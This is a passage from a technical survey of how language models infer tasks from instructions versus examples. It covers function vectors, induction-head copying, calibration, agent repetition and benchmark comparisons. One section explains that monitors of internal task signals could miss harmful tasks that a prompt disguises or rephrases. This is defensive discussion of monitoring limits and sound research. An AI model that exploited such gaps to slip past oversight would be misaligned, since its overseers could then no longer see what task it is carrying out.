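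When the gates blocked instructions, accuracy on the plurals task fell from 98% to 0% if the prompt used an instruction, but only to 92% if it used examples. When they blocked examples, accuracy fell to 0% with examples and to 21% with an instruction, so the separation on this task was less clean in that direction. Across all six tasks, blocking instructions largely preserved performance with examples on four, and blocking examples largely preserved performance with instructions on three.

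This experiment also has limits. Nam and colleagues compared prompts containing ten examples with prompts containing instructions and one example. They designed their search to separate the two abilities, so it shows that disabling some heads can remove one ability and spare the other, but not how many heads the two normally share.

Measuring one head at a time may also understate the effect of instructions. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo-2 models held information about the instruction at its last token, usually a full stop, before they had processed the question. When the researchers copied the vectors at this token into a prompt without the instruction, copying from two layers together helped more than the combined gains from copying each layer separately. Components that work only in combination score low when tested one at a time,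 which could make instructions look weaker and more diffuse than they are. However, the researchers didn't run the same test with examples.

### Signals that stay the same

A model may have inferred the same task even when its function vectors differ. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors built only from examples. It used seven relations between words, such as antonym and cause, and presented each as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. The four models ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

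The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. By this measure, function vectors for the same relation were nearly unrelated when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same question format had an average similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. Replacing examples with an instruction also changes the prompt's format, so it may change the function vector too.

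Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose output depended on the relation and not on the format. Of the top 20 such heads in each model, at most four were also among the top 20 function-vector heads. They called the summed outputs of the new heads concept vectors, and tested both concept vectors and function vectors on prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations. For the word "salty", these are the changes in Llama 3.1 70B's next-token probabilities.

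| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| Multiple-choice questions in English | An opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions made the model begin an answer such as "(a)", because it encoded the format as well as the relation. Concept vectors were more consistent but generally weaker, and had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples. The study didn't include instructions, so it doesn't show whether an instruction and a set of examples would produce the same concept vectors.

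Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared the heads used for instructions and for examples, and found much more overlap than Davidson and colleagues had. They translated each head's output into the vocabulary words it promoted most. For some heads, which they called lexical task heads, these words described the task. One such head promoted "cities" and "towns" after "The capital city of Japan is", and the same kind of word after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of prompt shared an average of 73% of their lexical task heads across 17 tasks.

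Davidson and colleagues found only four shared heads out of 20 in the same model, but they selected heads by their effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues selected heads by the meaning of their output and used a low threshold. A head qualified if one of its ten most favoured words described the task in at least 10% of prompts. Some of their instructions also contained that word, such as "city", so a head could have favoured it just by copying it from the instruction. Copying can't explain the result for examples such as "England: London", which name a city without using the word "city".

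Yang and colleagues also tested whether lexical task heads affect the answer. They averaged the heads' outputs from one kind of prompt, amplified them, and inserted them into a prompt with no information about the task. Outputs from instruction prompts and example prompts had similar effects, while outputs from a related task didn't help. But the heads accounted for anywhere from 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. They accept that function vectors are a separate mechanism and that lexical task heads are only part of the explanation.

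Their results also fit the view of examples as evidence about the task. Adding examples tended to activate more of these heads, and more strongly. In one prompt, the examples were "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", and the model had to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The second example was ambiguous because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Ambiguous examples of this kind weakened the heads for naming a maker and strengthened those for naming a country. Amplifying the heads for the right task corrected some wrong answers on other prompts.

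Examples and instructions may share even more of their internal representation in models that take both images and text. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) found that such models form a common task vector from examples and instructions. Studies may differ partly because of their methods, since researchers still disagree about which internal activity counts as a task vector (*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, 2026).

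Together, the studies suggest that these models form some representation of the task shared by examples and instructions, and that other heads that strongly affect the answer depend on how the prompt presents the task. This is well supported only for simple tasks with short answers. Davidson and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and left out several classification tasks because the instructions often didn't specify the answer format. Such tasks are common in practice, and examples may help with them in ways these experiments couldn't detect.

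### What each stage of training changes

Function vectors from instructions worked better in tuned models, so Davidson and colleagues built vectors in tuned models and added each one to the base version of the same model. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, accuracy rose almost to the level that the vectors had produced in the tuned versions. In the two Llama-3.2 base models, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

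The three base models that improved could evidently do the tasks once they had the right signal, so tuning had mainly improved how the network produces that signal from an instruction. This agrees with Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a base model can link instructions to suitable responses before instruction tuning.

The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo-2 at four stages of training, so Davidson and colleagues could see when the change happened. Vectors from instructions became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimisation. The final stage, reinforcement learning, added little. Vectors from examples worked at all four stages.

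Accuracy with ordinary prompts changed much less.

| Version of OLMo-2-7B | Input alone | Five best instructions | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16.9% | 82.4% | 72.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14.8% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| After preference optimisation | 14.0% | 83.2% | 76.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 14.7% | 83.6% | 77.4% |

The base model already followed these instructions nearly as well as the final version, so the improvement in the vectors must reflect a change in how the network organises information about the task more than a new ability to follow simple instructions.

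The table also counts against the claim that learning from examples is more basic, since this base model did better with instructions. Choosing the five best instructions for each model favored instructions, but the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still did better with examples despite the same selection.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested the same four versions of OLMo-2-7B on recalling information from earlier in the prompt. The base model failed on 194 of 400 items. Failures fell to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, 49 after preference optimisation and 48 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning again made a large difference, but preference optimisation mattered less than it had for function vectors. Each stage starts from the previous one, so neither study shows what preference optimisation or reinforcement learning would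 do alone.

Other evidence suggests that tuning mostly adjusts existing components. Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the task from a model's vectors at the end of an instruction. It was over 98% accurate for both base and tuned models, so the base models' vectors already differed by task. The researchers think tuning lets these vectors determine which later components the model uses, but they traced those components only in models with a billion parameters.

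*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) examined the attention heads that determine whether a model relies on the prompt or on its stored knowledge when the two disagree. Tuning changed the strength of these heads but mostly kept the same ones, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82 between base and tuned versions. Davidson and colleagues had suggested that tuning might create an alternative mechanism for instructions. Both could be true if the new mechanism consists of old heads with different strengths.

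### Monitoring which task a model has inferred

Davidson and colleagues warn that their results make it harder to detect harmful tasks by monitoring a model's internal signals. If a task always produced the same signal, a monitor could detect it even when the prompt disguised it. But function vectors taken from one kind of prompt worked less well on the other, so a monitor based on examples of a task might miss the same task when a user describes it in words. The researchers expect similar difficulties when a prompt mixes several forms, assigns the model a role or deliberately hides the task.

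Concept vectors and lexical task heads may be more suitable for monitoring because they vary less with the form of the prompt. But Opiełka et al. and Yang et al. used them to explain and steer models, not to detect disguised tasks. A monitor would also have to check the right tokens. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that, in Qwen3 models, effective function vectors tended to appear only at key tokens such as the colon before an answer. With Gemma 3 models, the same method couldn't produce vectors that worked without examples.

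A model also may not use information that can be read from its internal activity. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a version of Olmo 3 through reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall fell from 59% to 51%, but a classifier trained to read the same information from its internal activity showed no clear decline.

*Beyond Prediction* (2026) adds that detecting a task inside a model doesn't show which parts of the task the model has picked up, or whether the model has added something irrelevant. A monitor might identify the task as "reply to a customer" without revealing that the model has also inferred, from two examples, that every reply must begin with "Hi".

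## Why models copy examples word for word

A prompt writer adds an example to show a pattern, but the model also receives the example's exact words, numbers and length. Any of these can turn up in an output where they don't belong.

| What the model copies | In the examples | In the new output |
|---|---|---|
| An answer or label | "New York: 2" and "Lyon: 1", counting vowels | "Florida: 2", though Florida has three |
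| A stock phrase | "One moment, please" before one lookup | "One moment, please" before every lookup |
| A name or value | A reply telling Sam to expect a refund by Friday | A reply telling Priya "by Friday", when hers is due on Monday |
| An accidental pattern | Three replies of exactly two sentences | Two sentences on a question that needs five |

The vowel-counting case comes from *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, and the others are invented. A copied label or value is usually wrong, while a stock phrase can suit every reply and still annoy a customer who reads it five times. Accidental patterns are the hardest to detect, because the output may share no words with the examples. For instance, if the example labels alternate between "positive" and "negative", a model may continue the alternation regardless of the next review's sentiment.

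### How an induction head copies

Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) explains how such a head works with another in an earlier layer, using the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" as an example.

1. The earlier head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so the vector for "sat" now also contains information about "cat".
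2. The text ends with "cat". The induction head gives most of its weight to the earlier token whose record matches "cat", which is "sat".
3. The head's output raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.
4. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps raise the probability of "on", and so on to the end of the sentence.

When the model reaches "the", both "cat" and "mat" have followed that word before. Induction heads can match several recent tokens, so "on the" makes "mat" more likely. This probably helps explain why a model that starts copying a passage tends to continue, since each copied word makes the next match more specific.

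The copying mechanism doesn't use what the model knows about the subject. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a sequence of random tokens twice and checking which attention heads make the repeated tokens more likely. If a prompt contains a reply telling Sam "It should reach you by Friday", the words "It should reach you by" make "Friday" more likely in the reply to the next customer too, whatever the true date is. Olsson and colleagues also propose that a head can match similar tokens as well as identical ones. In a prompt that contains "Peru: Lima", "Egypt:" might then match "Peru:" and make "Lima" more likely.

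"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for large models. Even if induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy in larger models, as Yin and Steinhardt found, they could still cause copying errors.

### When the closest example has the wrong answer

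*From Copying to Composition*, by Yang and colleagues, uses a made-up language in which the correct answer to "big many lir =" is "lir-or-nak". Copying the endings from the closest example, "big one zot = zot-or-um", would instead give "lir-or-um".

That example is easy to copy by mistake because it matches the request on "big" and its first ending is right. Only the last ending is wrong, because the example has "one" where the request has "many". In many ordinary tasks, the answer to the most similar example is a good guess, as it was for the political texts in Mishra and colleagues' study, so a model that learned to reuse it would often be right.

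The table shows 11 of the 17 models tested. P(copy) is the copied form's probability divided by the combined probability of both forms. The next column shows how often the correct form was the most probable of four possible combinations, where chance is 25%.

| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first | Wrote correct form | Wrote copied form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% | 7% |
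| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.73 | 12% | 5% | 36% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.16 | 79% | 33% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.09 | 84% | 54% | 2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 95% | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Six of the 17 models had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, and eight had 0.30 or less. Copying fell as models got larger in the Qwen and OLMo-2 families. In the Pythia family it didn't fall steadily, and Pythia 12B copied far more than the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B.

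The amount of training explains part of this. Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from throughout its pretraining. Early on, the ending in the closest example influenced the answer more than the requested word, "many", did. This reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens. The correct form began to rank first more often than chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the share of prompts on which the model wrote it reached 15% only at about 3.6 trillion.

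Pythia's training stopped at 300 billion tokens, before the point at which OLMo-2 7B changed. But OLMoE-1B-7B, another model from the Allen Institute for AI, still favoured the copied form after 5 trillion tokens, so the data and the design of the network must matter as well as the amount of training.

Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 7B are base models. Yang and colleagues don't say whether their Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models are base or instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from those models' low scores whether instruction tuning reduces copying.

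To find out which part of the prompt determined the answer, the researchers blocked attention from the answer to particular words. Pythia 2.8B's answer depended mainly on the example. Blocking the example's misleading ending raised log p(correct) − log p(copied) from −2.1 to 2.6, so the model favoured the correct form. Qwen3 8B's answer depended mainly on the request, where blocking "many" lowered the same difference from 8.9 to −1.5 and made the model favour the copied form.

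### Suppressing the copy

Yang and colleagues also tested induction heads directly. They took the 16 Pythia heads that responded most strongly to a repeated random sequence and replaced their outputs with outputs from other prompts. When Pythia 2.8B was given the correct start of the word, this replacement raised the share of correct endings from 18% to 49%, so induction heads contribute to this copying error.

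When the model had to write the whole word, however, the share of correct forms rose only from 5% to 11%. The change also lowered accuracy from 81% to 56% on combinations that the prompt had already shown, where copying is correct.

In another experiment with a similar result, the researchers trained SmolLM2-360M, a small base model, with a penalty when ten attention heads that favour copying attended to the misleading ending. The share of the heads' attention on that ending fell from about a third to less than 1%, but the model never wrote the correct form. These models seem to copy because they lack the ability to produce the correct form.

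*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, an earlier study from 2024, had more success with suppression. It looked for individual neurons that caused copying. It defined a copying error as a wrong answer that matches one of the example answers, and found that most errors by three small models on three simple tasks were copying errors.

To find the neurons, the researchers gave models vowel-counting prompts and kept the prompts that produced copying errors. They then raised each neuron's weights from zero to their normal value in 20 steps. At each step, they measured how much a small further increase would change the gap between the probability of the examples' answers and that of the correct answer. Neurons with a larger total effect got a higher score. The researchers then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons in one layer to zero. They used further vowel-counting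 problems to choose the layer and the share of neurons, between 1% and 10%.

They then tested the altered models on 18 other tasks without choosing new neurons. These are the accuracies on capitalizing a letter.

| Model | Examples | Original | Copying neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 1 | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| OPT-350M | 4 | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 24% | 53% | 34% |
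| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| BLOOM-560M | 1 | 76% | 81% | 76% |

The gains were largest with a single example, when the model had little evidence about the task and one obvious answer to repeat. For GPT-2 Small, adding a second example helped far more than removing neurons did, which also shows that the model could already do the task. That may be why suppression worked here and not for made-up endings, since it can help only when the model is able to produce the correct answer.

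Yang and colleagues had better results when they trained a model to produce the missing answer. They trained SmolLM2-1.7B for another billion tokens, replacing 3% of the text with documents that contained definitions of endings followed by requests for combinations of them. P(copy) fell from 0.82 to below 0.01, and the model wrote the correct form on 99% of prompts. Training on real documents that defined a term and later used it made no difference.

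In larger models, the same kind of training didn't reliably help with other tasks that required combining rules, and OLMo-2 7B lost 17 to 22 points on one of them. Exercises in using labels defined in the text raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy with made-up labels by 4 to 18 points on three classification datasets, but didn't change its score on the word-ending task. No single form of practice in these experiments reduced copying in general.

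### Frequent and recent answers

A model can repeat an answer even if no example closely resembles the new input. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 four examples of completing a fact, such as a person's place of birth. The version with 2.7 billion parameters repeated one of the four answers on 50.2% of the questions, although the correct answer was among those four on only 24.7%. At least a quarter of its answers were therefore copied from the examples and wrong.

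In classification, the model favoured the most common label in the examples. This can make one example worse than none. Adding one example to the prompt lowered accuracy on a 14-topic dataset from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated that example's label.

The model also favoured recent labels. After three positive film reviews and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so recency outweighed the majority. Order mattered even when the labels were balanced. With one positive and one negative review, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

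GPT-3 had a third bias, towards words that are common in its training text. It chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although both were equally common in the test. This isn't copying, but Zhao and colleagues found that all three biases usually shift the probabilities in a similar way across inputs, so they could use one correction for all of them.

The correction, contextual calibration, replaces the new input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give "positive" and "negative" equal probability. In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The method divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A" and picks the larger result:

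```
new review:   positive 0.60, negative 0.40
"N/A":        positive 0.618, negative 0.382
corrected:    0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97
              0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05
```

The probabilities for the new review are invented. The correction changes the model's label for the review from positive to negative. In practice, the researchers averaged over "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string.

| Task and GPT-3 size | Examples | Before | After |
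|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2.7B | 8 | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| News topics, 175B | 4 | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| Film reviews, 175B | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Facts, 2.7B | 4 | 35.8% | 37.4% |
| Facts, 175B | 4 | 62.0% | 61.8% |

The correction improved classification a lot where the model was strongly biased, but it hardly helped with recalling facts, the task where GPT-3 had repeated so many answers. It applies the same shift to every question, so it can't fix an error that depends on the question. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, and for written answers it changes only the first token.

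*Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several successors to the "N/A" method. One uses random words from the task's own texts instead, which should estimate the bias more realistically. According to the survey, both methods can misjudge the bias when a task's inputs contain several sentences.

### Instruction-tuned models

The experiments on copying answers and labels mostly used base models. For instruction-tuned models, much of the evidence comes from practical experience. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1, a model released in 2025, warns that models may use sample phrases verbatim and start to sound repetitive, and advises developers to tell the model to vary them.

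The guide includes a prompt that follows this advice but doesn't report a test of it. The prompt sets up a customer service agent, lists phrases to say before a lookup, and tells the model that it may vary them. The phrases include "Let me check that for you—one moment, please" and "I'll retrieve the latest details for you now". In the one run printed, the model wrote "Let me check the latest details for you—one moment, please", which joins parts of the two phrases. One run is weak evidence, and the prompt's worked example also contains "one moment, please", so those words appeared in the prompt twice.

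*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* offers some evidence of how tuning affects reuse. It compared the base and tuned versions of eight Llama and Gemma models on how many grammatical constructions their replies shared with the preceding human turn. The tuned version shared more in all eight pairs, but its replies also contained more constructions that could match. With the number of constructions held constant, the odds of reusing one were about 40% lower for a tuned model than for a base model. The study covered grammar in conversations, and tuning may affect reuse of an example's wording differently.

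Current reasoning models copy a great deal from their prompts. Fang and colleagues tested seven models on mathematical problems set in long documents. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, between 20.0% (Claude) and 43.7% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the three-token sequences in the models' reasoning also occurred in the prompt. This overlap rose with prompt length in every model, and for Qwen-3.5-Plus it went from 41.5% to 70.8% at 64,000 tokens. Some of this copying is useful quotation, but at 64,000 tokens more than half of Qwen3.5-9B's ten-token sequences were also copied from the prompt.

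A single example can also change how an output reads without making it more correct. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had nine models write a controller's radio messages, with and without the full transcript of another flight. The transcript made eight models' messages more similar to the real ones, though the average gain in ROUGE-L was only 0.016. A judge's ratings showed no clear improvement (p = 0.55). The transcript shows how a controller talks, but the right instruction depends on the new aircraft's position.

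### Agents that repeat their own actions

An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The system adds each call and its result to the context before the model chooses the next call. After twenty steps, the context contains twenty situations, each followed by an action, so it has the same form as a few-shot prompt, although nobody chose the examples.

Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes how copying affected Manus, a commercial agent that makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task. When Manus reviewed 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because the context was full of them. It could then overgeneralise from earlier résumés or make things up.

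The Manus team added small variations to the record of actions and results, such as different templates, wording and order. Ji reports that this helps to break the pattern but gives no measurements. Ji also recommends never changing earlier parts of the context, because providers can reuse their computation for an unchanged beginning. For one Claude model, this cut the price of input tokens to a tenth. A developer following both recommendations would have to vary each entry when first adding it and not change it afterwards.

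Ji also recommends keeping failed actions in the context, arguing that this makes the model less likely to repeat them. In *Feedback That Backfires*, however, small models were more likely to repeat a failed tool call when it was in the context. A failed action gives the model evidence that the action doesn't work, but also an example to copy. Which effect is stronger may depend on the model, and Ji's experience is with much larger models than that study used.

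### Loss of variety in generated data

Developers often use a language model to generate training data for other models. Copying matters more in this use than in a single answer, because a phrase that is harmless once may appear in thousands of items. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts with three to five examples often produce better and more task-specific data, but that the data may repeat the examples' patterns.

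According to the same survey, a prompt without examples can also produce data with limited variety when a developer uses it repeatedly. So if a generated dataset is less varied than a real one, the examples may not be the cause. To find out, a researcher would have to generate data from the same model with and without examples, and with different sets of examples.

*BARE* (2025) found that base models generated more varied data than instruction-tuned ones, though individual items could be worse. In its method, a base model writes the items from a few examples and an instruction-tuned model improves them. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on data from either kind of model alone.

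*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) gives the model a different real text to rewrite each time. In one test, the model rewrote 100,000 online posts to remove toxic content. The rewritten posts were much more varied than conversations generated without source texts, and slightly more varied than the originals. Each rewrite probably stayed close to its source, but the dataset didn't become repetitive because every source was different.

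When a model writes a long list in one response, its first items may affect the rest. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that early ideas make similar ones more likely, so a list of product ideas might keep combining sensors with some kind of analytics. But *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) cites earlier work in which asking for several items at once made paraphrases more varied. Earlier items can also show the model what it has already written, so they may make the list either more or less varied.

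### What reduces copying

Changing the examples is the best-supported remedy available to a prompt writer, although most of the evidence is indirect. Adding a second example nearly eliminated GPT-2 Small's errors in capitalising letters, and using new source texts kept generated data varied. Examples that differ in names, phrases, length and order give the model less to repeat and make it clearer which features the writer intended.

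Removing a misleading example can also help. When Yang and colleagues deleted the closest example, log p(correct) − log p(copied) rose by 3.3 in Pythia 2.8B. In Qwen3 8B, which rarely copied, the difference fell by 0.2. A prompt writer should therefore check that a model is copying before removing an example that may be useful.

A placeholder replaces a value that belongs only to the example:

```
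Hi [first name], your refund went out today. It should reach you by [date].
```

OpenAI's customer service prompt uses a placeholder in "Okay, here's what I found: [response]", but the guide doesn't test whether it reduces copying. A model could copy "[date]" just as it could copy "Friday". A program can easily find a leftover bracket, but a wrong date is harder to find because it looks like a correct one. However, "[date]" doesn't show how to write the date, so the prompt needs a separate instruction for the format.

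A description of the desired output, such as "write a short, friendly message before each lookup", gives the model no example phrase to copy. In a related test on generated data, *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization* found that prompts specifying features such as style and length produced more varied data than prompts naming only the category, though still less varied than real data. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that encouraging models to "think outside the box" made their ideas moderately more novel. The models still returned to familiar solutions, so a description can't be relied on to prevent repetition that comes from the model's own tendencies.

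The evidence that telling a model not to copy works is weaker. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, the researchers noticed during manual testing that models sometimes answered from an earlier medical note that resembled the new one. They added an instruction to prevent this, but they also ran each case of the main test in a separate session, which removed the earlier notes. The study therefore doesn't show whether the instruction worked.

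*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity* mentions research in which people borrowed from examples without realising it, even after being told not to. Models may differ from people, but Farajidizaji and Raina found that small models often gave their usual answer when told to do something else. An instruction not to copy will therefore probably work better in large models. It may also be safer not to quote the forbidden phrase in the instruction, since that puts another copy of it in the prompt.

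A developer can also compare each output with the examples and reject it if the two overlap too much. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) used such a filter to remove training instructions that resembled test questions. The filter compared sequences of 13 characters and removed any instruction with a similarity of at least 0.8. This catches nearly identical texts, but it would miss most copying from examples. If a 200-character reply copied "One moment, please" from an example, the phrase would account for only 6 of the reply's 188 sequences, or about 3%.

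A filter for copied phrases would instead have to look for any long sequence that appears in both the examples and the output but not in the new input. A program can check for copied names and values by listing those in the examples and searching the output for them. Both checks are easy to build, though none of these studies measured how many copying errors they would catch. Neither would detect a reply that is two sentences long only because the examples were. To prevent that, the writer can use examples of different lengths or state that the length should depend on the question.

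## When examples help, when they harm, and what happens in a conflict

When a prompt includes examples, the model may copy from them or infer the wrong task. Examples also make the prompt longer. A model that gains a lot from examples can still do better with them overall, but one that could already do the task from an instruction may do worse. The outcome also depends on whether the examples agree with the instruction, which they may not after someone edits one and forgets to update the other.

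### Base models

Since GPT-3, the usual view has been that base models need examples. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested eight base models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations such as doses and risk scores. Prompts with examples had eight worked solutions for GSM8K but only one for MedCalc. Each model made 20 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right.

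| Base model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5% | 83.3% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5% | 93.3% | 61.9% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3B | 56.7% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% | 93.0% | 52.1% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8% | 95.4% | 51.7% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 97.1% | 63.0% | 79.0% |
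| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 76.2% | 89.4% |

Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models improve with examples, but their results on GSM8K are mixed. Four models improved and four got worse. The average score rose by 2.3 points, but by only 0.2 points without Llama-3B. The other seven models already solved at least 86% of the problems with no examples, so they had little room to improve.

On MedCalc, six of the eight models improved, but some of the figures look like mistakes. The paper gives results for seven categories of calculation. Without examples, Llama-3B and SmolLM-3B have identical scores in six of them. Qwen3-0.6B with one example matches Qwen3-8B without examples in all seven. Two different models would almost never match in so many categories, so someone probably copied the wrong rows into the tables. That makes at least one of the two large falls in score, for SmolLM-3B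 and Llama-3B, unreliable.

The four models with no duplicated rows each gained 9 to 16 points from the example. This is reasonable evidence that an example helps large base models with clinical calculations. A worked calculation can show a formula or scoring rule that the model doesn't reliably recall, whereas GSM8K needs only school arithmetic.

Examples can also make base models worse. Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tested two base models and three tuned ones on nine datasets in 56 languages. On several classification tasks, the base models did much worse with examples than without. When Llama 2 13B had to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, four examples raised its accuracy by 2.3 points in Japanese but lowered it by 10.3 points in English. But both base models usually benefited from examples when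 they had to write an answer, as in translation.

The scoring helps explain this difference. For classification, the researchers compared the probabilities a base model gave to the permitted answers, so the model didn't have to produce an answer in the right format. Examples therefore couldn't help by showing the format, which is much of their value when a base model writes freely.

### Instruction-tuned models

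Munjal and colleagues also tested the tuned version of each model, and all eight improved on GSM8K with examples, most by a wide margin. Llama3-70B rose from 58.15% to 91.51%, and Kimi-K2 from 67.63% to 95.83%. They infer that tuning makes models depend more on examples.

But the tuned models' scores without examples probably don't reflect their ability. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 84.84% without examples, 17 points more than Kimi-K2, which is over a thousand times its size. The tuned models had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, whereas a small helper model extracted the base models' answers from free text. Kimi-K2's low score is more likely due to formatting failures than to poor arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues found such failures in other GSM8K results.

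The two kinds of model also sampled their 20 attempts differently. Each of a base model's attempts began with a different first token, while the tuned models used a temperature of 0.05, so low that most of their attempts would have been nearly the same. The base models therefore had more distinct chances to find the answer.

#### When the choice of examples stops mattering

Earlier work had suggested that a developer should pick the best examples for each new input. Srivastava, Golechha and colleagues (2024), in *NICE*, tested whether this was still worthwhile when the prompt contained a detailed instruction. For each test input, they sorted the available examples by similarity to it and divided them into ten groups. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo four random examples from one group at a time, and compared the average score over all the groups with the score for the best group:

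NICE = average score over the groups / score for the best group

Suppose the best group gives 80% accuracy. If the average is 76%, the NICE score is 0.95, and careful selection adds little. If the average is 24%, the NICE score is 0.30, and selection matters a great deal.

| Task | NICE without an instruction | NICE with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
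| Type of question (TREC) | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Writing shell commands (NL2BASH) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Turning requests into a formal notation (MTOP) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Breaking questions into steps (Break) | 0.43 | 0.20 |

A detailed instruction removed almost all the benefit of choosing examples on TREC, but selection still mattered on MTOP and Break. The MTOP instruction explained how to nest brackets but didn't list the names that go inside them, such as those of the possible user intents. The model could get those names only from the examples, and examples similar to the new request were more likely to contain the right ones. The low score is therefore partly due to the missing names, and a complete list might have raised it.

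In a separate test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team compared random examples plus a detailed instruction with carefully chosen examples and no instruction. The random examples with the instruction did as well or better on the six tasks with high NICE scores. Because this test changed both the examples and the instruction, the NICE scores are better evidence about whether the choice of examples matters, although they rest on only 50 test inputs per task. A NICE score near 1 means that one set of examples works about as well as another. It doesn't show that examples are useless, because the calculation never includes a prompt without examples.

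#### Replacing examples with a formatting instruction

Zhang and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples, and found that the effect of examples on tuned models depended on the instruction. Without examples, the tuned models often added phrases such as "Sure! I can help you with that", which lowered their scores under automatic grading. When the researchers added instructions about the output format, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on two question-answering datasets with no examples than they had with four examples and the original instruction. Llama 2-Chat, a weaker model, still needed the examples in most languages.

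They also tested examples with wrong answers. These are GPT-4's F1 scores on XQuAD, one of the question-answering datasets, with four examples in the prompt. F1 gives credit for partial overlap with the right answer.

| Instruction | Examples with correct answers | Examples with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2 | 63.6 |
| With formatting rules | 79.3 | 79.8 |

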